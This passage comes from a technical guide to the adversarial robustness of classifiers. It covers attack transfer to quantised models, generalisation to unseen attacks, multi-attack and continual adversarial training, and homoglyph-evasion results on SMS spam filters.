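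How well examples transfer depends on the attack. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so even a small shift in the boundary from rounding can restore the correct answer. AutoAttack's examples probably transfer better because most of its attacks use the whole budget. A team that replays examples should therefore generate them with the full budget, as with the examples used for augmentation.

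This distinction helps to explain why older studies often credited quantisation with improving robustness. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati found that quantised models resisted all their attacks better, but they made the examples on a PC before moving them to the phone, so some of the apparent gain may have come from poor transfer. Shrestha (2024) concluded in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* that quantised networks offer some resistance because direct attacks need larger changes to fool them. An attacker can avoid that difficulty by making the examples on another model.

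In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, recorded only the labels it returned, and trained a full-precision network to imitate it. The imitation agreed with the classifier on roughly five out of six images. Gradient attacks on the imitation, with the usual budget of 8/255, produced examples that cut the 8-bit model's accuracy by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best direct attack using the 8-bit model's scores cut it by only 19.7 points.

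Larger, more visible attacks also still work after rounding. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that adversarial patches, which heavily alter one area of an image, succeeded more than 70% of the time against networks with only 2-bit precision.

The cleanest comparison comes from Rehman and Shafique, who simulated 8-bit rounding so that they could attack every version with gradients. One of their networks had a clean accuracy of 57.4% in both full precision and 8 bits. PGD reduced this to 22.8% in full precision and 22.6% in 8 bits. They measured how well examples transferred as follows:

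transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred examples) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value of 1 means that transferred examples reduce accuracy as much as direct ones. Examples from the full-precision network reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 22.78%, so the efficiency was (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994. From the 8-bit version to the full-precision network, it was 0.997. Removing half of the network's weights (*pruning*) lowered the efficiencies to 0.963 and 0.928, but the pruned network was just as easy to attack directly.

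With 70% of its weights pruned, the network had an accuracy of 25.96% before the attack, little better than guessing among four classes. PGD lowered accuracy only to 24.01%, which could easily be mistaken for strong robustness.

Rehman and Shafique also exported their 8-bit models to TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks, and ran them on a small Jetson computer. The exported models gave the same answers as the simulations on 95% to 98% of inputs, both clean and adversarial. For one network, accuracy under PGD was 27.6% in the simulation and 27.8% on the device. A team can therefore develop its attacks on a good simulation, but the final test should still use the exported file.

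None of these networks had gone through adversarial training, so the results show only that quantisation doesn't protect an ordinary model. They don't show whether a hardened model keeps its protection. Costa and Pinto did test hardened models. After PGD training, their CIFAR-10 classifier was 82.2% accurate on clean images in full precision and 81.8% in 8 bits. On AutoAttack examples made on the full-precision version, accuracy was 69.3% in full precision and 73.2% in 8 bits. Whenever a training defence worked in full precision, it also worked after quantisation.

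The result is encouraging, but the changes to the images were very small. In the test without defences, AutoAttack's largest change to any colour value averaged less than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A stronger attack with somewhat larger changes reduced the same hardened classifier's accuracy to 2% in full precision and 18% in 8 bits. Costa and Pinto also tested input defences, but only with examples made for the undefended models, so their good results are weak evidence of protection against attackers who know about the defences.

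A team should therefore measure robust accuracy before and after export, on the same inputs and at its own budget. If robust accuracy is clearly lower after export, the team can continue adversarial training with simulated rounding and the straight-through estimator, then export and test again.

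## Measuring protection against attacks not used in training

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the attack that the training program uses, but real attackers choose their own. Suppose a team trains a phishing filter with PGD and an L∞ budget of 0.1. After deployment, the filter can meet four kinds of unseen attack:

- **Another algorithm within the same budget.** The attacker uses Square Attack instead of PGD, but still changes no feature by more than 0.1.
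- **A larger budget.** The attacker changes features by up to 0.2.
- **Another norm.** The attacker changes one feature by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone.
- **Another kind of change altogether.** The attacker makes the logo appear slowly or replaces letters with lookalikes, which no limit on the size of feature changes describes.

A model that makes no mistakes within the budget resists every attack algorithm that stays within it. If a new algorithm succeeds within the budget, the training attack missed some of the worst inputs. In the other three cases, the attacker uses changes outside the set that training covered, so even perfect training doesn't guarantee protection against them.

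### Gain and gap

To measure protection against an unseen attack, a team needs the accuracy of three models under that attack: the ordinary model, the hardened model, and a specialist trained on the attack itself. Two differences then describe the result:

gain = hardened model's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy

gap = specialist's accuracy − hardened model's accuracy

Either number can mislead on its own. If the three accuracies are 95%, 97% and 98%, the gap is only 1 point, but hardening added little because the ordinary model already resisted the attack. If they are 5%, 50% and 90%, the gap is 40 points, but hardening stopped almost half of the attacks that used to work.

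The comparison is fair only if the team tests all three models at the same attack strength and, for filters, at the same false-alarm rate on unaltered inputs. The team must also keep the attack out of every decision about the hardened model, including the choice of budget and checkpoint, because an attack used to select the model is no longer unseen.

### Another algorithm within the same budget

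Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and tested it with three attacks at that budget. The hardened network classified 52.39% of images correctly under FGSM, 43.10% under PGD and 31.29% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network scored 21.11% under FGSM and zero under PGD and AutoAttack. Hardening gained about 31 points against AutoAttack, but testing with PGD alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about 12 points.

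The drop from PGD to AutoAttack is often much smaller. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained lost less than 2 points, and the ResNet-18 that Gonçalves and colleagues trained with the plain method kept 44.28% under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu's training probably made their network unusually good at resisting PGD in particular. Since the drop varies so much between training runs, a team has to measure it on its own model.

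There is less evidence on tree ensembles. In the test described in the previous section, retraining on Square Attack examples produced little or no clear improvement against HopSkipJump.

### A larger budget

Hou and Liu also trained a separate network at each of several budgets and tested each network at every budget with 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
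|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The network trained at 2/255 has 79.28% accuracy against attacks at that budget and 28.68% at 8/255. At 8/255, the ordinary network has 0% accuracy and the network trained at that budget has 43.10%, so training at a quarter of the budget gave two-thirds of the protection. With AutoAttack, the share drops to 57%, because the network trained at 2/255 has 17.95% accuracy and the one trained at 8/255 has 31.29%.

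The worked example of adversarial training shows why protection extends past the training budget. The hardened filter gave the phishing page a score of 1.02, and an attacker with budget ε can lower that score by 2.72ε. The filter therefore still catches the page at any budget below 0.375, although training used only 0.3. After an ordinary training step, the limit was just under 0.30. Each page has its own limit, so accuracy over many pages falls gradually as the budget grows.

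Training at the largest budget an attacker might use reduces accuracy on clean inputs and against smaller attacks. The network trained at 8/255 is 11 points less accurate on clean inputs than the ordinary network, and 3.5 points less accurate at 2/255 than the network trained at that budget. If most attackers make small changes, the model trained at the larger budget makes more errors overall.

The result for text was less favourable. Hou and Liu trained a classifier of news articles against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. The attack's budget limits how far a replacement's embedding may lie from the original word's. At a budget of 0.9, the ordinary classifier was 7.9% accurate, one trained at 0.3 was 8.2% accurate, and one trained at 0.9 was 23.3% accurate. Training at 0.3 therefore added only 0.3 points and left accuracy 15.1 points below that of the classifier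 trained at 0.9. This is probably because a larger budget for text allows new words, such as "check" in the earlier example, whereas a larger budget for images mostly extends the same changes.

### A model that receives the budget as an input

Hou and Liu propose a single network that replaces the whole set of specialists. It takes the attack budget as a second input. A small added network turns the budget ε into two lists of numbers, Γ(ε) and B(ε), which adjust the signals inside the main network:

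adjusted signal = (1 + Γ(ε)) × signal + B(ε)

During training, the program picks a random attack budget for each example, attacks the example within that budget, and gives the network the budget's value. The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6%. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the ResNet-18 version did slightly better than the best specialist at every nonzero budget in the table, and its clean accuracy was 93.85%.

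These results are weaker under a stronger attack and on a harder dataset. The next table compares the network with the specialist trained at 8/255 when both are attacked at that budget. WideResNet-28-10 is the larger of the two network types.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Specialist | Network given the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.10% | 45.16% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 31.29% | 25.28% |
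| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 45.09% | 46.63% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 37.51% | 24.47% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | PGD | 36.76% | 34.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 39.61% | 21.82% |

Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the specialists under all three attacks, but under AutoAttack at 8/255 it is 6 to 13 points worse. A network that gains under PGD and loses under AutoAttack may be partly masking its gradients. On Tiny ImageNet, the larger version has only a little over half the specialist's accuracy, even under PGD.

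The network also needs the attack budget as an input, which attackers don't reveal. When Hou and Liu set this input to no attack and then attacked the ResNet-18 version at 8/255, its accuracy was 11.68%. A team could always enter the largest budget it expects. With the input fixed at 8/255, the network had 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% under PGD at 8/255, both better than the specialist, but its AutoAttack result at that budget is still the 25.28% in the table. Hou and Liu leave estimating an unknown budget to future work.

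The tests included budgets not used in training. At 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, with the input set to 8/255, the network beat the 8/255 specialist by about 3 to 4 points. All three budgets are smaller than the largest one used in training, so the results show that the network handles intermediate budgets but don't show whether it withstands stronger attacks.

### Another norm

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. The sets of changes they allow overlap, but neither contains the other. As the discussion of smoothing showed, an L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74. An attacker who puts an L2 change of 0.5 into one colour value moves it sixteen times as far as the L∞ budget allows. Spread evenly over the image, the same L2 change moves each value by only about 2/255, which L∞ training covers. Some protection should therefore carry over from one norm to the other,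 but less when the attacker concentrates the change in a few places.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how much carries over. They trained 48 networks to recognise photographs in 100 ImageNet classes, each hardened against one of eight attacks, and tested them at a wide range of strengths. Some attacks are naturally harder to resist than others, so the researchers compared each network with what specialists had achieved. For each attack, they chose six strengths and calculated

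score = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

For an attack that warps the image, for example, the specialists' best accuracies at the six strengths add up to 402, so a network whose accuracies add up to 201 scores 50. The score is a percentage of the specialists' total, not an accuracy. An undefended network scores above zero because weak attacks often fail.

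The table gives results for ordinary training and for some of the L∞ and L2 budgets. The L2 budgets are on the 255-step colour scale, where 2,400 is equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 6 steps. The last column is the average over six further attacks, which the next part of this section describes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
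| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Much of the protection carried over between these two norms. The network trained with an L2 budget of 2,400 scored 79.6 against L∞ attacks, 72 points above ordinary training and less than 10 points below the best L∞-trained network. L∞ training at 4/255 gained 56 points over ordinary training against L2 attacks and came within 15 points of the best L2-trained network, but L∞ training at 32/255 fell 47 points short of it. A team that compared only L∞ scores would have preferred the 32/255 network to the 4/255 network, although it is much weaker against L2 attacks.

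The attacks in this study had to make the classifier assign each image to one randomly chosen wrong class. That is harder than causing just any mistake, so the underlying accuracies are not comparable with the AutoAttack figures for other networks.

### Another kind of change

The six held-out attacks make up ImageNet-UA, a test that Kang and colleagues designed for attacks the defender did not foresee. One is L1, a limit on the total change, so the average still includes one unfamiliar norm. The other five work differently:

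- Elastic moves pixels short distances so that the image warps slightly.
- JPEG alters the compressed form of the image instead of its colours.
- Fog, Snow and Gabor cover parts of the image with fog, snowflakes or striped patterns.

Gradients guide all of them. Random snow did little harm, whereas lighter snow placed by the attack produced confident mistakes.

Without hardening, the average score was 14.0. Moderate L∞ training at 4/255 raised it to 42.3, so training on one attack helps against quite different ones. But L∞ training at 32/255 raised it to only 31.8. The best L2 network scored 50.7, and training on L2 and L∞ together added only 0.2. Networks trained on the individual attacks still did much better, scoring above 80 on each of them and often above 90.

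Kang and colleagues interpret the decline from 42.3 to 31.8 as a sign that strong L∞ training fits a classifier to L∞ changes and leaves it less robust to others. To see one way this can happen, suppose a phishing filter adds up ten weighted features and flags a page if the sum is positive. One strong feature is 1.0 on phishing pages and −1.0 on legitimate ones. The other nine are weak, at 0.2 and −0.2 respectively.

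1. With an L∞ training budget of 0.1, the attacker can lower each weak feature on a phishing page only to 0.1. All nine still point towards phishing, so training continues to use them.
2. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can lower them to −0.1, so they now point the wrong way. Training reduces their weights to zero, and the filter relies entirely on the strong feature.
3. This second filter is the right choice for an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3. The sum falls only from 1.0 to 0.7, whereas a filter that gives all ten features a weight of 1 falls from 2.8 to −0.2.
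4. A different attacker can change only one feature, but can reverse it completely. Changing the strong feature to −1.0 defeats the second filter at once. The filter with ten equal weights still has a sum of −1.0 + 9 × 0.2 = 0.8 and flags the page.

Stronger training against one attack can thus discard evidence that is useless against that attack but valuable against another.

The type of training mattered more than the loss of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell to 70.8%, but the network trained with an L2 budget of 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, and still scored 50.5 on the held-out attacks. This counts against the simpler explanation that strong training makes the network worse at everything.

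Data augmentation and larger training sets can also provide some protection. AugMix, a training method that mixes several randomly altered versions of each image, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training another network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both gains are much smaller than those from adversarial training, but neither method reduced clean accuracy. A team that can't accept lower clean accuracy could start with this kind of augmentation.

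### Average and worst-case protection

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) reports both average and worst-case performance for 16 hardened CIFAR-10 models, because an average can hide the most effective attack. The models were tested against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types were L1, L2 and L∞ changes, and the others included colour shifts, two ways of warping the image, and changes to its JPEG encoding. For each of the 180 combinations, the model's accuracy was expressed as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack.

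A model trained on three norms with extra data had the best average, 67.76. A model trained only on L2, with a million generated images, averaged 65.44 and had higher clean accuracy, 91.79% against 88.87%. On average, the leading models reach about two-thirds of a specialist's accuracy, although their training covered less than a tenth of the attacks.

Every model in the comparison lacked useful protection against at least one attack. The best worst-case score was 3.30. Since a specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, at least one attack reduced even that model's accuracy to 3.3% or less. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

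The worst case is a severe standard here because the benchmark includes very strong attacks. Its L∞ changes go up to about 25/255, three times the usual limit, and its L2 changes go up to 2.5, five times the usual limit. A low score may therefore come from an unfamiliar strength as well as an unfamiliar kind of change. The scores on individual attacks are clearer evidence that the kind of change matters. Even when scores were averaged over all strengths, no model scored above 38.48 on elastic warping or above 50.35 on the other warping attack.

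Warping is difficult for models trained on limited colour changes because a tiny movement can greatly change pixel colours. If an attacker shifts the edge between a black area and a white one by a single pixel, the pixels along the edge change by the full range, about 32 times the usual L∞ budget. People barely notice the shift, but L∞ training does not prepare the model for it.

The two best models in the worst-case ranking were trained on changes limited by LPIPS, which uses a separate neural network to measure how different two images look. This limit allows many kinds of change at once, including small movements. But the models' clean accuracies were only about 72%, and their worst-case scores of about 3 were still poor.

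When Dai and colleagues trained networks with this method for longer, the average score rose but the worst-case score fell. Elastic warping caused the drop, since the worst scores for all the other attacks improved. Early stopping based on the training attack would not reveal this problem. A team needs at least one attack of a quite different kind in its validation tests, and another that it saves for the final test.

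### Network size and pre-training

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines which design choices help a model handle input changes it was not trained on. It covers fine-tuning on small datasets, a common situation for teams hardening a model they did not build. The study tested every combination of 40 pre-trained networks, two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three fine-tuning methods across six image datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. All were trained on L∞ changes of up to 4/255, then tested on clean images, L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and common image damage such as blur, noise and snow.

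The main score is the sum of a configuration's accuracies on the six datasets under each of five test conditions, so the maximum is 30. The best score was 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%, achieved by a large convolutional network pretrained on a large labelled image collection and then trained with TRADES for 50 epochs. On two datasets, the best configurations stayed above 80% in all five conditions, so good protection across several kinds of change is possible on some tasks.

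These scores only partly measure protection against unseen attacks, because training had covered two of the five conditions, clean images and L∞ attacks. Every configuration also used adversarial training, so the comparison shows which hardened models did best but not how much better they did than models trained without it.

The results for small networks are the most relevant to models on phones. Among networks with 5 to 10 million parameters, the best score was 15.83, an average of 53%, from a network that combines convolutions with transformer attention layers. The average correlation between rankings under different test conditions was 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. A good L∞ result is therefore a weaker guide to performance against other attacks when the network is small, and a phone model needs separate tests for each. However, the measure ignores the sign of each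 correlation, so a strong trade-off between two conditions would also count as a close relationship.

The best score from fine-tuning the whole network was 61% higher after 50 epochs than after five. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or updated only the final layer, the best results came from networks whose pre-training included adversarial training. A team with little computing power would therefore do well to look for a robust pre-trained model first.

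Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally protected better against unfamiliar attacks than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, and their attacks included adversarial warping and colour shifts, whereas *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used pre-trained networks and applied warping only at random. Larger networks may both benefit more from pre-training and fit the training attack more closely. Until someone tests these effects together, size alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

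### A spam filter trained on two attacks and tested on seven others

The closest evidence for a phishing filter comes from text messages. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a spam filter based on BERT, a language model. (A different Salman and colleagues designed denoised smoothing.) Their dataset has about 67,000 messages from 2012 to 2024, 39% of them spam. The filter was 99.33% accurate on unaltered messages.

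They then made nine kinds of altered spam. Six make visible edits to common spam words, such as adding a space, dropping a letter or substituting a related word. The other three use invisible characters, homoglyphs, or control characters that make text display in a different order. The attacks left web addresses and phone numbers unchanged, so the altered messages could still serve the spammer's purpose.

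One version of the filter was trained on only two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters, and another was trained on the full range. The table shows the share of altered spam that each version caught for the seven attacks that were left out of the first version's training.

| Attack | Ordinary filter | Trained on two attacks | Trained on the full range | Gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
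| Extra space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Symbols such as "@" for "a" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| Related word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Reordered text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 38.4 | 19.8 |

The experiment by Salman and colleagues shows little about whether protection transfers between the five visible edits. They conclude that it transfers almost completely to attacks of the same class, because the gap there is at most 2.3 points. But the ordinary filter already caught 94% to 97% of these messages, so the gap could hardly have been large. The gains are only 2 to 3 points, and with 300 test messages the margin of error on each figure is about as big. The researchers had also trained a simpler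 filter, fastText, and repeating the experiment on it would have been a better test because it caught only 71% to 76% of messages with visible edits.

The homoglyph results are the study's clearest evidence that training on some attacks gives partial protection against others. Training on two other attacks raised the share of homoglyph messages the filter caught from 41.3% to 79.7%. That filter still missed one in five, while the filter trained on homoglyphs missed one in 200.

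The 99.5% figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers had altered the test messages beforehand, so no attacker had adapted them to the fully trained filter. Hardening also increased the filter's false alarms on legitimate messages from 0.30% to 0.82%, which may account for some of the extra spam it caught.

Homoglyphs are a practical threat. Salman and colleagues sent altered messages between real phones and found that homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact, while the control characters that reorder text did not. Three commercial spam-blocking apps caught 79% to 90% of the unaltered spam but only 40% to 43% of the same spam with homoglyphs. Unicode normalisation with a table of lookalikes can close most of this gap, but a team can apply this kind of fix only to attacks it has thought of.

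### Combining different filters

To defend against attacks that nobody has thought of, Salman and colleagues tried an *ensemble*, a group of models whose outputs are combined. Text attacks often fail to transfer between models that split words into tokens differently, so a message that gets past one filter may not get past another. The ensemble consisted of fastText, an LSTM, and the BERT filter trained on two attacks, and it flagged a message if any of the three did.

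The group caught 88.6% of the homoglyph spam, compared with 79.7% for its BERT filter alone. If the three filters had made their mistakes independently, the group would have caught about 96%, so the filters often missed the same messages. When the voting rule required at least two filters to agree, the group caught only 48.6%, because the two weaker filters could outvote the hardened one.

Flagging a message on a single vote also adds up every filter's false alarms. The group wrongly flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.82% for the single BERT filter trained on the full range of attacks. Suppose 100,000 messages arrive and 5% are spam, none of it altered:

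| | Single fully trained filter | Group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught, out of 5,000 | 4,933 | 4,974 |
| Legitimate messages flagged, out of 95,000 | 779 | 2,793 |
| Share of flagged messages that are spam | 86% | 64% |

The group catches 41 more spam messages and blocks about 2,000 more legitimate ones. If spammers used homoglyphs in every message, the single filter would still do better, catching 99.5% against the group's 88.6%, because it had trained on them. The group is therefore a poor substitute for training on a known attack. It may do better against attacks that none of the filters trained on, but it produces the extra false alarms whether or not such an attack ever comes.

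Larger groups had a worse balance between catching spam and letting legitimate messages through. Groups of five or seven ordinary filters wrongly flagged about 11% of legitimate messages and caught 85.0% of the homoglyph spam, less than the group of three that included the hardened filter caught. Salman and colleagues recommend strict voting or the smallest group for bank alerts and one-time passwords, where blocking a real message can lock someone out of an account.

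## Training against several attacks and updating after deployment

Hardening a classifier against one attack protects it only partly against others, so a team that knows of several attacks should train on all of them. The team also needs a way to update the model when someone finds a new attack.

### Average loss and worst loss

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe the two standard objectives. In both, the training program runs every attack on every training input. It then trains either on all the resulting adversarial examples or only on the one with the highest loss. If attack i turns the input x into xᵢ, and there are n attacks, the objectives are:

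average loss = average over (x, y) of [ (1/n) × sum over i of L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

worst loss = average over (x, y) of [ max over i of L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

The two can rank models differently. Suppose a spammer can alter a message by substituting homoglyphs or deleting words, and a team compares the scores that two filters give the altered message. A score of 0.5 or more means spam, and the loss is −ln(score).

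| | Score after homoglyphs | Score after deletions | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Filter B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Filter B catches both versions of the message and has the lower worst loss, but filter A has the lower average loss even though it misses the message after deletions. A spammer who can try both attacks on filter A will settle on deletions, so worst loss is usually the better objective for security.

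*Union accuracy* measures robustness to several attacks. It is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every attack, and it can be much lower than the accuracy under any single attack. If a filter catches 70% of messages under each of two attacks, its union accuracy can range from 40% to 70%.

Both objectives take far more computation than training on one attack. With four ten-step attacks, training on the average loss takes 44 forward and backward passes per batch, 40 for the attacks and 4 for the weight update. Training on the worst loss takes about 41, plus a few forward passes to compare the losses. Training on one attack takes 11, and so does a compromise that picks one of the four attacks at random for each batch.

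Tramèr and Boneh tested both objectives on CIFAR-10 with L∞ and L1 changes. Models trained against a single attack, and tested on that same attack, were 71.0% accurate for L∞ and 66.2% for L1. A model trained on the worse of the two attacks' losses classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks, and one trained on the average loss classified 59.4% correctly. The model trained only against L∞ classified 16.4% correctly under both, so training on both attacks was worthwhile.

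The same approach failed on handwritten digits when the attacks used three norms. Union accuracy was only about 50%, partly because the networks learned to mask their gradients under L1 and L2 attacks. Attackers can also combine attacks. One CIFAR-10 network had a union accuracy of 65.7% against L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, but Tramèr and Boneh reduced its accuracy to 56.0% by mixing weaker versions of the two.

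Worst-loss training also works poorly when one attack is much stronger than the rest, because that attack nearly always has the highest loss and the program trains on little else. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports this effect as the budget for PGD increases. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) adds that both objectives can settle on unexpected trade-offs between attacks, which vary by dataset. A team should therefore track accuracy under each attack during training and reduce the budget of any attack that dominates without good reason. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids a joint loss by training a separate network for each norm and periodically merging their weights.

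### Fine-tuning when a new attack appears

Training from scratch on every known attack gets slower as the list grows. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, propose updating the existing model instead:

1. Train a model on the attacks known at the start, and deploy it.
2. When a new attack appears, fine-tune the current model for a short time, in their tests 10 epochs after an initial 100.
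3. Deploy the result, and repeat step 2 for the next attack.

Fine-tuning a model only on a new attack makes it less accurate under the attacks it was trained on earlier. A CIFAR-10 network trained on an L2 attack was 69.7% accurate under that attack. Fine-tuning it on StAdv, an attack that warps the image, reduced its L2 accuracy to 45.5%. Fine-tuning it next on an L∞ attack reduced its StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.2%.

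The main remedy is *replay*, including the old attacks in every update. The program can run all the attacks and train on the worst, or pick one per batch. Dai and colleagues mostly picked one per batch, using a rule from Croce and Hein that makes the probability of picking an attack proportional to its recent loss. If the recent losses are 0.6 for the old attack and 1.2 for the new one, the program picks the new one two-thirds of the time.

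In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) add a small component for each new attack to select which parts of the network to use. After training on seven attacks in turn, their ImageNet classifier was 61% to 64% accurate under each, compared with 55% to 58% for the best rival method. But a second network has to select the component for each input, which gives attackers another target.

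### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Dai and colleagues also add a penalty to the loss, based on a bound for the difference between a model's losses under two attacks, A and B. Let h(x) be the model's logits for an input x. Let d_A(x) be the furthest that attack A can move them:

d_A(x) = max over x′ that A can reach of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Define d_B(x) in the same way. If the loss under A is the higher of the two, then with probability at least 1 − ρ,

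loss under A − loss under B ≤ M × (average of d_A(x) + d_B(x) over n sample inputs) + D

M is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit. D accounts for the error from estimating the average from a sample and equals M′ × √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), where M′ is the largest possible loss.

If neither of two attacks moves the model's outputs far, their losses can't be very different. The proof compares both attacked versions with the original input. If A moves the logits by at most d_A and B by at most d_B, the two sets of logits are at most d_A + d_B apart, and the losses differ by at most M times that distance.

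For example, a two-class filter might give a phishing page logits of (2, 0), with phishing first. Suppose attack A can move them as far as (1.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.85, and attack B as far as (1.7, 0.3), a distance of 0.42. The losses are 0.37 and 0.22, so the gap is 0.15. For this loss M is √2, so the bound without D is 1.80, twelve times the true gap.

The penalty makes the distances smaller:

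total loss = adversarial loss + λ × average of d(x)

where d(x) is the distance for the attack in use, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, attack A on the example page adds 0.42 to the loss of 0.37. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but applies to the logits instead of the probabilities.

The bound suggests why the penalty might help, but it doesn't prove that an update will preserve old protection, because it compares two attacks on one model rather than one attack on the model before and after fine-tuning. A small gap between the two losses is also no use if both are high, as can happen with a model that gives every input the same output and therefore has no gap.

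### What the updates achieved

The main test on CIFAR-10 introduced four attacks in order: L2, StAdv, L∞ and Recolor, which shifts an image's colours. The table shows the results after the model had trained on all four. For methods that train from scratch, the time includes training only up to the best epoch.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
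| Fine-tuning on the newest attack only | 90.41% | 2.49% | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuning on one attack per batch | 86.64% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
| The same, with the penalty | 87.62% | 34.92% | 3.35 |
| Fine-tuning on worst loss | 83.64% | 36.02% | 8.45 |
| From scratch, average loss | 87.77% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| From scratch, worst loss | 84.30% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.32% | 30.76% | 13.15 |

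The penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points, from 29.44% to 34.92%. Dai and colleagues name only three attacks when they introduce this result, but the figures cover all four. An attacker who can choose among the four still succeeds on 65% of images.

Fine-tuning on worst loss without the penalty did slightly better, at 36.02%. Total training time was almost the same, 26.75 hours against 26.86 with the penalty, because the penalty made updates faster but roughly doubled the initial training time. The penalty also gave 4 points more clean accuracy.

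Most of the penalty's benefit came before any update. After training only on L2 changes, the network had a union accuracy of 31.27% across the four attacks with the penalty and 1.24% without it. The first update lowered the penalized network's union accuracy to 15.29%, because fine-tuning on StAdv weakened it against L∞ changes, which it had not yet trained on. Together, the three updates raised union accuracy by less than 4 points. The StAdv and Recolor tests used only 20 steps, so stronger attacks might lower these figures.

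Dai and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They also tried a second sequence of attacks: L∞, StAdv, Recolor, L2. The next table gives union accuracy after the last update, with one attack per batch.

| Dataset | First attack | Without penalty | With penalty | From scratch, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 37.44% |
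| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette | L2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette | L∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 19.15% |

The headline gain is thus one of the two largest of the six results, and in one case the penalty did harm. The order of the attacks mattered more than the penalty on all three datasets, so a team that already knows several attacks should try more than one starting attack. Training from scratch is often still better when it is feasible.

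### Rapid updating or broad robustness

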